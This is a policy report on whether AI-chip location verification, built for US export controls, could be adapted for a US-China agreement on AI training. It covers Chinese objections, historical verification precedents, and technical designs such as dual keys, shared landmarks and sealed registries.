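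Treaty research could also turn out not to need help from export controls. For example, if a government funded a pilot in one of its own data centres, and a red team tried and failed to hide a training run there, the equipment would be ahead of anything export controls have produced for checking what chips do, even if it had never been used anywhere else.

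## Does its origin in US export controls spoil the technology for joint use?

The technology's origin in US export controls makes joint use harder but does not rule it out. However well a location check works, it is no use to an agreement with China if China won't accept it. The United States is developing these checks to enforce rules directed against China, and Chinese officials have already cited them as a reason to distrust American chips. Most of China's likely objections concern who controls the present system and who gets its data, and both could change. But China might also object that taking part could make it appear to accept the export controls, and better engineering would not answer that political objection.

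### What China has done and said

The dispute began with the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to stay within the export rules. On 21 July 2025, just after the Trump administration decided to let Nvidia sell it there again, China's Ministry of State Security warned on WeChat that foreign manufacturers might have built backdoors into chips and devices that would let them take control remotely. It suggested that people in sensitive posts use Chinese chips and operating systems, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025).

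Ten days later the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain the H20's security risks and submit proof. *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), from the state news agency Xinhua, reports that the regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for "tracking and positioning" functions on exported chips, and a disclosure by American experts that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. Less than three months after members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, American plans for tracking chips were already causing trouble for an American company in China.

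The regulator cited what Americans had said about Nvidia's technology. Neither Xinhua's report nor the notice that Geopolitechs translated describes a backdoor found in an H20. Under Chinese law a summons is not normally a penalty, and the likely fines were small, at most 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) for the company. The bigger threat was a formal cybersecurity review. The American memory-chip maker Micron failed one in 2023, and some operators of critical infrastructure then had to stop using its products.

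The day after Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, a commentary titled "Nvidia, how can I trust you?" demanded "convincing security proofs", according to InnovationAus' *Nvidia must provide 'security proofs' to regain trust*. China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, points out that the commentary appeared only on the WeChat commentary account of the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, under a young editor's name. It never appeared in the printed paper, where commentaries carry the leadership's considered views, though news organisations around the world attributed it to the *People's Daily*. China Media Project calls the post an "attack-dog tactic". The commentary was therefore a way to put pressure on Nvidia and is weak evidence of settled policy.

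The most detailed Chinese case against the technology is Yuyuantiantan's *How the United States Installs 'Backdoors' in Chips* (2025), an essay published on 10 August. Reuters' *Nvidia H20 chips 'unsafe for China', says Chinese state media* (2025) describes Yuyuantiantan as a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. The essay explains how landmark servers can estimate a chip's position from its response time. It presents this as part of a larger American plan that also includes operating licences, records of what users train and limits on linking chips into large clusters. Its main source for the plan is a report on "on-chip governance" from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

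The essay also describes how someone could build a shutdown function into an H20, such as a circuit that cuts the power after 500 hours of use, but it gives no evidence that Nvidia has done this. It concludes that the H20 is unsafe, wastes electricity and is not advanced, with about 20% of the H100's computing power, and that Chinese customers can choose not to buy it.

Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported, citing unnamed sources, that Chinese authorities had already sent notices to a range of companies discouraging use of the H20, most strongly for government and national security work. It is hard to tell how much fear of tracking motivated the notices, because China also wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, and a security warning about Nvidia serves that goal too.

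The H200, a much stronger chip, sold hardly any better. When Trump approved its sale in December 2025, analysts doubted that the Chinese authorities would let companies buy it, TRT World reported. Nvidia announced in March 2026 that it was resuming production for China, but by August its revenue from Chinese data centres was still near zero, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump's chip remarks* reported that on 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China, including the H200. The article gave no reason. Discouragement by Chinese officials could explain the weak sales, but so could American licence conditions.

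Some Chinese institutions still want the chips. In November 2026 reporters asked the Foreign Ministry about Northwestern Polytechnical University, which had reportedly obtained several H200s despite the export controls. Spokesperson Mao Ning said she was not aware of the situation and criticised the United States for "overstretching" the idea of national security (Global Times, *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions*, 2026).

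China reacted more sharply to the remote-access rule that BIS announced on 16 November. Another spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, called it a typical act of "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" (Global Times, *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*). Long-arm jurisdiction is the Chinese government's term for applying American law to what people do in other countries. The commerce ministry promised countermeasures if the United States enforced the rule (Stanciuc, 2026, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*).

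These statements were about the controls, not the tracking software. At least one Chinese technology site, 快科技, reported calmly that Nvidia would make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for foreign neoclouds. Its article *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026) says the tool should not be understood as a built-in GPS locator or a remote shutdown system. This is a trade journalist's description, not an official position, but it shows that Chinese readers can find the distinction in their own press.

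### Buyers in Southeast Asia and the Gulf

Governments in Southeast Asia and the Gulf have mostly cooperated with the American controls while trying to protect their data centre industries. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required permits to export high-performance American AI chips or transport them through the country. After BIS listed Megaspeed, Malaysia's investment agency prepared to advise data centres not to host or serve any of the seven listed companies (*Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, The Business Times, 2026). By then, Malaysia was also considering a law to let the government monitor data centres and their use of advanced chips (*Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*, AsiaOne, 2026).

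Malaysia wants the information that China fears the United States will collect. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told Parliament on 1 December, "We do not even know who is importing these chips." Bloomberg's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs* reports that he has asked the United States for a list of importers so that Malaysian officials can build a registry and check whether anyone ships the equipment elsewhere.

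The planned registry would leave a large gap if it were used for an international agreement on AI. Data centres would have to declare only GPUs that are subject to US export controls, Johari said in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). If that excludes Huawei's chips, a site with 10,000 of them and no other GPUs would have nothing to declare. That makes sense for enforcing American rules, but an agreement to limit training runs would have to cover every make of chip.

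Malaysian operators are more cautious than their government. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told the newspaper that confidentiality agreements bind most operators, and that companies that only rent out space may not know who uses the computers. He wants operators to have a secure way to report to the authorities without exposing commercial secrets. YTL Power, which runs a data centre complex in Johor, says the American remote-access rule doesn't affect its business of supplying space, power and cooling.

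The United Arab Emirates has more to gain from cooperating. The United States eased its controls on the country on 10 July 2026 (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). Two Emirati companies, G42 and its cloud division Core42, can now buy advanced chips without a licence. In November the country was among nine US partners that pledged to safeguard sensitive AI technology. Chiara Spina, a professor at the business school Insead, said in The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (2026) that closer scrutiny could help the Emirates, which could compete by investing in extremely safe data centres. A seller of such data centres could advertise its location checks.

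But the American permission expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS renews it or the two companies become American. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) found that export control experts had never seen such a condition and didn't know how the companies could meet it. Even a partner that cooperates fully can't be sure how long the benefits will last. The same doubt could apply to China, which Americans suggest might accept checks in return for easier access to chips.

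### The argument from origins

Malaysia and the Emirates are customers whose access to chips depends on American approval. China is the country the controls are meant to stop, so its objections go deeper. The case for refusing has four premises:

1. An American company controls the chips' secret keys and firmware.
2. The location data helps the United States enforce its laws against China.
3. A system that can locate chips could later be able to disable them.
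4. Accepting the checks would mean accepting the export controls behind them.

Yuyuantiantan's essay contains versions of the first three premises, and the Foreign Ministry's complaints about long-arm jurisdiction suggest the fourth. Together they are good reasons for China to refuse the system that Nvidia runs today. They are reasons to refuse every system built from the same parts only if the features China objects to are inseparable from the technology, and that has to be settled for each premise.

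### Who holds the keys?

Nvidia installs the keys in its chips, writes the firmware and runs the servers that time the replies. How much this matters depends on who is checking whom. China has to worry about false evidence if it checks a data centre in Texas, and about firmware that does more than sign messages if the United States checks one in Shenzhen.

Suppose an agreement requires 10,000 GPUs to stay at a declared site in Texas, and China runs a landmark nearby that times their replies. China can trust the clock because it runs the landmark. But if Nvidia had kept copies of the GPUs' secret keys, ordinary computers at the site could use them to send correctly signed replies on time while the GPUs trained a model somewhere else.

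Yuyuantiantan's essay argues more broadly that users of CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, have to install new software to get its latest features, and that an update could carry instructions that activate a backdoor. This is possible in principle, but every Chinese laboratory that uses Nvidia chips already takes that risk. A delay check adds one small function to firmware that the owner has to trust anyway. The objection therefore applies to any use of American chips, and the Chinese authorities have acted on it by discouraging state bodies from buying them.

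The United States would face the same problem if it wanted to check Huawei's chips, because it would have to rely on keys that Huawei had installed. Any agreement between the two countries would face this difficulty, whoever had developed location checks first. The difficulty comes from the current design, which can change, and engineers have proposed several ways to let both sides inspect the keys and firmware.

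### Who gets the data?

China's objection is accurate. BIS audits will draw on Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, as CBS News reported. When Nvidia announced this, it also created the post of vice president for global intelligence and national security. That would probably reassure an American regulator, but a Chinese negotiator would want to know who else receives the data.

Data from a treaty could also incriminate the state that supplied it. An agreement would probably begin with each country declaring the chips it has. Tavenner cites an estimate of 450,000 or more smuggled chips, which would equal two-fifths of all the chips Epoch AI attributes to China, although the two estimates may not count the same things. If China declared even half of the smuggled chips, its list would include more than 200,000 that American law did not allow it to have. BIS could use the serial numbers to trace the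 distributors who sold them and put the current owners on the Entity List.

China would probably leave smuggled chips out of its declaration unless the United States promised not to use the declaration for export enforcement. Washington could offer an amnesty for declared chips, but Congress would find that hard to accept after a month of anger over smuggling.

States also have a recent reason to fear that a list of data centres would help an enemy choose targets. Attacks in March 2026 hit two of Amazon's facilities in the Emirates and damaged two data centre zones, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026). Satellites can already find the largest sites, so such a list would reveal most about small ones.

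Changing where the data goes is technically easy. An independent body could hold the records and tell each government only whether a declared site had passed. The hard part would be getting the United States to give up information it already collects and uses.

### Can a locator become a kill switch?

The suspicion that tracking will lead to remote shutdown has some basis in American proposals. Foster mentioned the two together when he proposed that chips without a valid licence should not start, and the Chinese regulator also did so in its notice. They are technically separate, because a delay check doesn't let the landmark control the chip.

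A shutdown function doesn't need a location check either. The 500-hour timer in Yuyuantiantan's essay would work without any outside connection. The essay even argues that a shutdown function in the H20 would cause no "collateral damage", because Nvidia sold the chip almost only in China.

Location checks are more closely connected to a kill switch for chips that Nvidia sells worldwide. To shut down H200s in China without affecting those in Japan, Nvidia would need to know where each chip was, which a location check would show. A government that already had a kill switch would then be more tempted to use it, because it could do so with less harm to its allies. This is the best version of the objection, but it still depends on firmware that can stop the chip. Whoever controls the firmware updates could add that function whether or not the chip responded to location checks.

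China would therefore need assurance about the firmware above all. A clause in an American law would not be enough, because a later Congress could repeal it. An agreement could forbid shutdown functions and let both sides verify that a chip was running firmware they had approved. It could instead require chips to block forbidden training runs, as some designs for treaty hardware would. China might accept that if American data centres used the same device and neither government could operate it alone.

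### Would taking part endorse the controls?

Changing the firmware cannot resolve the objection about legitimacy. If China let BIS check the location of chips in Shenzhen, it would accept that an American agency may decide which chips belong there. Under an international agreement, the checks would rest on a different authority, because China would have consented to them and the United States would be subject to them too. The two governments could also state in the text that taking part does not affect their positions on export controls. Diplomats often use such clauses to keep a dispute over one issue from affecting another.

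That wouldn't stop China from asking for looser controls in return, which many American supporters of verification would refuse. Offering looser controls can also backfire. According to Yuyuantiantan, the think tank's report suggested easing restrictions for "low-risk Chinese customers" as an incentive for chipmakers to add the features the US government wanted. An American reader might see that as a concession to China, but the essay cited it as a reason to be suspicious of the US decision to let Nvidia sell the H20.

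The summons also shows that China wants some verification of its own. The regulator asked Nvidia to prove that the H20 has no hidden functions, and the commentary the next day asked for better proof. China needs reliable evidence about what the firmware does, and so does the United States if it is to know where the chips are. This shared need is a more promising place to begin talks than the export rules.

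### What China could ask for in return

China can refuse American checks more easily than Malaysia can because it has its own chips. The fewer Nvidia chips Chinese companies buy, the less of their computing power an American location system can track. To check Huawei's chips, the United States would need China's agreement, and China could demand equivalent checks on American data centres.

Even under identical rules, American companies would have far more chips to declare than Chinese companies. Epoch AI attributes only about one in eighteen of the AI chips it has counted to China. China would gain a lot of information, which gives it a reason to want joint checks despite their origin in US export controls. American companies and their government might be the ones to refuse, because they would disclose more, though much of the debate assumes that China is the one that needs persuading.

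### How earlier verification tools fared

Tools that one government built against another have become part of agreements before, and nuclear-test seismology is an encouraging case. In the 1960s the United States paid for a network of about 120 standard seismograph stations around the world, largely to detect underground Soviet nuclear tests. Scientists anywhere could obtain the recordings. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests set up an international network that sends its data to every member state. The treaty has never entered into force, but the network operates, and both China and the United States host stations.

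Delay checks closely resemble seismology, which also locates events from the time signals take to travel. Any country can build the instruments and repeat the calculation. But an underground explosion sends out waves whether or not the responsible government cooperates, while a delay check requires the chip to answer with a key that its maker controls. The precedent therefore supports sharing landmarks and timing data, but it doesn't solve the problem of who holds the keys.

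Reconnaissance satellites began as a much more hostile tool than chip tracking. The United States first recovered film from one in 1960 and used the pictures to count Soviet missiles and choose targets. In 1962 the Soviet Union asked the United Nations to declare such spying unacceptable. It was launching its own satellites by then and soon dropped the demand. In the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, the two countries promised not to interfere with each other's "national technical means of verification", which both understood to include satellites.

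Satellites built for spying could still be used to verify US-Soviet arms agreements because each side had its own and could trust its own pictures. China could not check chips in the US as independently, because it can't time a signed reply from a chip in Texas unless the owner lets the message through. It would need its own landmark servers and would have to negotiate a right to use them, which the Soviet Union never had to do for its satellites. Satellites can still help to find large undeclared data centres, and the precedent applies fully to that use.

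Nuclear safeguards are the closest precedent, because they also began as a condition of sale that one exporter set for its own purposes, and international inspectors later took them over. From the mid-1950s the United States exported research reactors and nuclear fuel under bilateral agreements that let American inspectors check how the buyers used them. In 1963 the United States and Japan agreed that the International Atomic Energy Agency would take over the checks under their agreement, and other countries followed.

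But those buyers were mostly friendly countries that wanted American technology. The Soviet Union never accepted American inspectors under such agreements, and the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty did not oblige the nuclear powers to open their own facilities. The precedent is therefore a good guide to what Malaysia or the Emirates might accept, but a poor one to whether China would accept inspectors. An international body could take over a registry that BIS or Nvidia had started in Malaysia or the Emirates, and Malaysia's plan for its own registry would be a step in that direction. The precedent does show how a powerful country can make its demands look fairer. In 1967 President Johnson offered to let the agency inspect American civilian sites, partly to answer complaints that the planned treaty was unequal.

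Nvidia and its critics both cite the Clipper chip as a precedent. The US government announced it in 1993 as an encryption chip for telephones. Officials could use a copy of each chip's key to listen in when the law allowed, and two government agencies would each hold half of every key to prevent abuse. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could get around this access. Few people bought the phones, and the government abandoned the chip within a few years.

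Clipper and a delay check are much less alike than Yuyuantiantan's essay suggests, because Clipper gave officials access to private conversations and a delay check reveals only a rough distance. Clipper is more relevant to the question of who should hold the keys. Its keys were divided between two agencies of the same government, which reassured few people who distrusted that government, and buyers could choose other products, as Chinese buyers can choose Huawei. Handing Nvidia's part of the system to another American organisation would probably not reassure Chinese buyers either.

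The UN inspections in Iraq are the most worrying case. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council set up a commission to find and destroy Iraq's chemical, biological and long-range missile programmes, and governments lent it many of its experts. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used the commission's operations to eavesdrop on Iraqi military and security communications. For years Iraq had accused the inspectors of spying. It had obstructed them from the beginning, so the spying did not cause all of the distrust, but it made the accusation very hard to answer. The inspectors had left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and that commission never went back.

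Iraq had just lost a war and had little choice about inspections, whereas China could refuse. But using the same data for two purposes carries a similar danger. If American agencies used location records from a joint system to choose companies for the Entity List, China could reasonably treat the system as an extension of BIS, even if every measurement was accurate.

The Security Council replaced the commission in December 1999 with one whose inspectors had to be UN employees. Iraq did not let them in until November 2002, under threat of invasion. The United States could limit the use of location records much earlier. If the Chip Security Act passes, Commerce will write its first rules in 2027 and could then allow companies' records to be used only to find diverted chips.

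## How could the system be changed so that neither side has to trust the other?

A rule limiting what BIS may do with location records would still require China to believe an American promise. Engineers can reduce the need for trust by letting each side check the system for itself. Nvidia now certifies the chips' keys, signs their firmware, runs the landmarks and hosts the results, which BIS can use in audits. If the United States set up a registry of chips, BIS would probably run it. Governments could share each of these jobs or give it to someone else, though some changes would cost far more than others.

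### Keys that both sides certify

A chip's certificate is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to that chip, and only Nvidia signs the certificates for its chips. China could add its own signature, but that signature would mean little unless China knew that the matching secret key existed only inside the chip. If Nvidia had kept a copy of the key, no later test of the chip would reveal that.

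If Nvidia and its suppliers let them in, Chinese inspectors could watch at the factory as each chip generated its key, then sign the resulting public key. But they couldn't tell by watching whether the circuit had picked the key at random or from numbers its designer could predict. Baker and colleagues list key generation among the challenges of relying on an untrusted chip designer, though they think these challenges may be solvable.

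Alternatively, each side could install its own secret key, and the chip would sign every reply with both. Someone who had copied only Nvidia's key then couldn't forge a reply that China would accept. New chips would need protected storage for the second key. Inspectors might be able to add the key to chips already in use if the firmware allowed it, but they would have to go to the chips to be sure which machine was receiving it. Ten thousand GPUs at eight to a server fill 1,250 servers, so a team that handled 50 servers a day would need 25 working days.

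Alpay and Alpay avoid relying on the manufacturer's key by combining the delay measurement with a hardware fingerprint, as Tee and Happel also propose. Each government could keep its own file of fingerprints. But someone would have to measure every chip first, and Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that their method gives weaker guarantees than a key.

Both sides also need a way to cancel stolen keys. Cancelling keys is routine in cryptography, but a government that could do it alone could make a compliant data centre fail its checks. The agreement would need to require both sides to sign any cancellation, or at least require an inspection before a failed check counted as a violation.

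### Firmware that both sides can rebuild

Attestation shows which firmware a chip has loaded, but not what the firmware does. If Nvidia published the source code, Chinese engineers could look for shutdown functions in it. They would also need to know that the chips run that code and nothing else. With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the published code gets exactly the same file, so the engineers could compare their file's fingerprint with the one the chip reports. But competitors and attackers could read the code too.

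This doesn't work for the lowest layers of firmware. *Double Blind Evals* (2026), which discusses AMD and Intel processors, points out that these layers are closed-source and outsiders cannot rebuild them, so users have to trust the manufacturer. It adds that a chip can't misreport which version of the layers it is running, and that the layers are identical for every user, so a cloud company can't alter them to target one customer. Identical firmware is less reassuring to a state, because the manufacturer could put a hidden function in every chip and use it against only one country.

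The first firmware that runs on a chip reports on itself, so a malicious version could hide that it had been changed. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors may have to scan the memory that holds it. Manufacturers often burn this firmware into the chip, where no later update can change it.

Even if the current firmware does what Nvidia claims, Nvidia could sign a different version tomorrow. Petrie and colleagues propose requiring several states, or a large majority of those taking part, to sign any change to the rules their devices enforce. An agreement could apply the same requirement to all firmware, provided the chips stopped accepting updates that only Nvidia had signed. Neither government could then change the firmware alone, even for urgent repairs. If researchers found a flaw that exposed secret keys, Beijing could take months to review the fix or demand something in return for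 its signature.

Petrie and colleagues also suggest that devices might have to install an update regularly, perhaps every three months, or stop working. If both governments had to sign each update, either could shut down the other's chips by refusing to sign. It would be safer to let a chip with expired firmware keep running and count it as unverified.

### One chip, two landmarks

Landmarks are the easiest part to share, since each side can run its own. A second network would roughly double the cost of the landmarks. Countries that host the landmarks would have to accept both networks, and data centre owners would have to let messages from both through their firewalls.

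Suppose an American company declares under a US-China agreement that it has an H100 in Kuala Lumpur. Washington wants to know that the chip isn't in China, and Beijing wants to know that the company hasn't moved it to an undeclared site in Japan or the United States. Washington runs a landmark in Singapore and Beijing runs one in Penang, in northern Malaysia. Each is about 300 km from Kuala Lumpur, and they are about 600 km apart. Under the delay formula, the chip can be at most 100 km from a landmark for each millisecond of round-trip time.

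| Washington's reading, Singapore | Beijing's reading, Penang | What the readings imply |
|---|---|---|
| 8 ms | 6 ms | The chip is within 800 km of Singapore and 600 km of Penang |
| 8 ms | 60 ms | Washington has its answer, but Beijing doesn't |
| 2 ms | 3 ms | The readings can't both come from one chip in one place |

From the first pair of readings, Washington learns that the chip isn't in Shenzhen and Beijing learns that it isn't in Japan. Each relies only on its own clock, and neither learns which building the chip is in. If they share their results, both can narrow the location to the area where the circles overlap, but each has to trust the other's figure.

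In the second case, Beijing's limit is 6,000 km, a range that includes Japan. This doesn't contradict Washington's result, because Washington's whole circle lies inside Beijing's. The network may have been slow, the owner may have delayed only the replies to Beijing, or Beijing may have reported a false delay to make the company look guilty. Repeating the test would help if the network was slow, but not if either of the other explanations is true.

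The governments could settle the question with a shared site, where both clocks would be connected to one optical fibre through a passive splitter, a piece of glass that sends part of the light to each. The chip would sign a combination of two random numbers, one from each government. Each government would start its clock when it released its own number, so the other could not have given the chip a head start. If the clocks recorded different arrival times for the same reply, one of them would be wrong, and technicians from both sides could examine them.

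The third case is a real contradiction. The chip would have to be within 200 km of Singapore and 300 km of Penang, but those circles don't touch, because the cities are 600 km apart. One operator may have lied about its clock or the location of its landmark. Or both operators may be honest, and two machines, one near each landmark, may have copies of the same key. The readings don't show which explanation is right, so the next step would be to send inspectors to the declared site and have the chip sign a message in front of them.

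Two landmarks can also both wrongly confirm a chip's location, because a computer in Kuala Lumpur with a copy of the chip's key would pass both checks. If Beijing runs its own landmark, it doesn't have to trust Washington's clock, but a copied key would still work.

The two governments would also have to agree on what counts as a pass. If a chip had to pass at both landmarks, either government could make it fail by falsely reporting a slow reply. If one pass were enough, Washington could vouch for a chip that had moved. Malaysia or an international body could run a third landmark, and a chip would then need any two passes, but Beijing might suspect the third operator of siding with Washington. If a failure led only to a joint retest, the governments would have much less incentive to lie.

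The statistical methods in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suit this arrangement less well than circles do, because they rely on past measurements, which would give the two governments more data to argue about.

### Answering only yes or no

Whoever runs a landmark sees the reply time, and a fast reply may reveal more about the chip's location than an agreement requires. The owner can prevent this by adding delay. If Beijing only needs to know that the chip is within 3,000 km of Penang, the owner's equipment can hold each reply until about 30 milliseconds have passed. The chip still meets the requirement, and Beijing learns nothing more from the timing. The owner would also have to send the messages through a relay, since an internet address might identify the data centre. The relay can only make the reply slower, so it can't help an owner cheat.

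Checks that use more sensitive data need stronger safeguards. Specialists in nuclear disarmament have worked on the same problem, because inspectors have to confirm that an object is a warhead without learning how to build one. Britain and Norway began working on it together in 2007. Their solution was an information barrier, which Hoibraten (2011) describes as a system that takes data from a measuring device and reports only whether they pass or fail criteria set in advance.

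Britain and Norway agreed on one design and each built a prototype. The prototypes were as simple as possible, ran on batteries and used cheap commercial parts, which made them easier for both countries to understand. The first field test was in June 2009, at a mock dismantlement facility in Norway, according to a report by the UK government (2010) to a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The countries swapped roles for the exercise, so Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, played the nuclear state hosting the inspection, and Britain played the inspector from a country without them.

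The UK government's *UK arms control verification programme* sets a standard that would suit AI chips. Both parties must approve the equipment against an agreed specification, and it must be unable to acquire sensitive information or do anything except the agreed tasks. A jointly designed location device could meet this standard by sending each government only "inside the agreed area" or "not shown to be inside".

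Building such trust was slow even between allies. Britain and Norway were still working on the barrier between 2010 and 2015 (NPT Review Conference, *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative*, 2015). They also ran six exercises with students from countries including Russia, Egypt and the United States to study how inspections build confidence. A 2020 presentation by Chambers, in *Non Proliferation Nuclear Forensics*, still listed how to trust equipment supplied by another party as a question to answer. The project also concerned a small, simple device made in tiny numbers. An H100 is far more complicated, so the example supports building a new device together more than jointly approving Nvidia's chip.

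### A registry with sealed entries

A registry could also work without giving the other side a full list of who has which chips. Each government could write an entry for every chip with its serial number, site and owner, and share only a hash of the entry. A hash is a short fingerprint that can't be turned back into the original, but anyone who later receives the original can check that it matches. Each entry would also need to include a long random number, or the other side could guess entries until one matched the hash.

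At first the other government would learn only how many entries the list had. It could then choose some at random and ask to see them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes this kind of check for a similar scheme. As with random checks on chips, opening about 3,000 entries would usually be enough to find a false one if 0.1% of them were false. For a list of a million chips, that is about 0.3% of the entries.

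Opening an entry gives the chip's recorded site, but someone must still check that the chip is there. Sealed entries don't reveal chips that nobody registered. But inspectors could ask for the entry of any chip they found in a data centre, and the owner couldn't add one afterwards without changing the list. Petrie and colleagues propose that an international body run the database. Spies would target that body, but they would have less to steal if it held mostly hashes.

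### Looking for hidden functions in a finished chip

All of these changes rely on the chip doing what its designer claims. A hidden function might be a few extra transistors among billions, which do nothing until the chip receives a particular signal. Testers are unlikely to send that signal by chance. If it were a 128-bit number, a tester making a billion guesses a second for a year would try about one in 10²² of the possibilities.

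Inspectors can examine the circuit instead. They strip the chip one layer at a time and photograph each layer with an electron microscope. Companies already use this method to investigate failures and patent disputes. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, with details measured in nanometres. Baker and colleagues suggest working on several copies of the chip at once and scanning only the most important parts, such as the security module. But the inspectors would then have to check that the module controls the chip and isn't a decoy.

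Scanning a chip with an electron microscope destroys it. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024), on building protected hardware that outsiders can verify, recommends a procedure called cut-and-choose, in which the maker delivers a batch, the other side picks some chips at random to scan, and everyone uses the rest. As with diverted chips, scanning a random sample of 300 would probably expose a maker who had altered 1% of them. At $30,000 each, those 300 chips would cost $9 million. X-ray methods that leave the chip intact look promising but are at an early stage of research.

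The inspectors also need a trusted layout to compare the images with. Without one, interpreting the images is subjective and error-prone, according to *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026). Even with a trusted layout, the comparison wouldn't reveal a hidden function that Nvidia had included in the original design, because every chip would match the layout. Destroying more chips wouldn't help. The inspectors would have to understand the design itself, which would require Nvidia to disclose some of its most valuable secrets.

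Inspectors can't currently prove that a modern AI chip has no hidden functions, though they can compare sampled chips with a reference, check reported firmware and confirm that a chip performs roughly as specified. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the available countermeasures, found that none was sufficient alone and recommended combining several. Ansari cites a four-level scheme for auditing AI. Its top level includes destroying hardware samples, and its designers called the highest levels "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

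### Separate devices outside the chip

A small device attached to the server is easier to examine than the GPU. Baker and colleagues recommend that both sides use the same open design, keep it as simple as possible and take apart a random sample. They also recommend physically limiting what the device can transmit. Petrie and Aarne add that different parties, such as a Chinese company and an American one, could make the processor and its tamper-resistant enclosure, so that a cheat would have to defeat both parts.

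Cankaya and colleagues go further with a design, not yet built, that has no processor both sides must trust. It records a data centre's traffic so that an auditor can check it later. Each government relies on its own devices and uses passive splitters to watch what the other's devices send. When the system needs a random number, each side commits to a number before either reveals theirs, and the device combines the two so that neither side can choose the result. The researchers expect a small team of engineers to need a few months to build a demonstration. A similar design could be used to check where chips are.

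However, a separate device shows only its own location, not the GPU's. It could exchange rapid signed messages with the GPU to show that the two are close together, but those messages would again rely on Nvidia's key. Sealing both in one enclosure would avoid this, but every server or GPU would need an enclosure, and a sample would have to be inspected for tampering.

### What to build in before there is an agreement

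Export-control systems could keep these options open at little cost. The most useful step would be to let a chip answer any landmark its owner approves, not only Nvidia's. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS could ask exporters or users to contact the nearest landmark from time to time. If Nvidia published the message format, the same function could later contact a Chinese landmark in Penang. Nvidia could also publish the location function's source code in a form others can rebuild, and release a dated list of public keys as it makes each batch of chips, which would make it harder to add fictitious chips later.

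Governments can wait longer to decide how to handle results and registries, because they can later change how they store and share new records, though they can't take back records they have already used to put companies on the Entity List.

Other features have to be in the chip when it leaves the factory. These include a protected circuit, storage for a second key that the first key doesn't control, and permanent start-up code that requires two signatures. An update could add a second signature check to the software that runs above the start-up code, but if the start-up code accepts Nvidia's signature alone, Nvidia could remove that check. It is also too late for anyone to witness how an existing chip generated its key.

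Petrie and colleagues expect early joint checks to rely on hardware built for other purposes, including export controls, even though no international inspectors watched it being made. Experts from each side would then review the designs, take samples apart and draft a replacement that all parties could approve. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* recommends a publicly backed, open research programme on verification hardware, which could start work on that replacement earlier.

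Chipmakers could meanwhile leave space for a second signer's key in their next designs and keep it empty until there is an agreement. They would have to disclose this space publicly, because China's regulator would call an undocumented place for someone else's key a backdoor.
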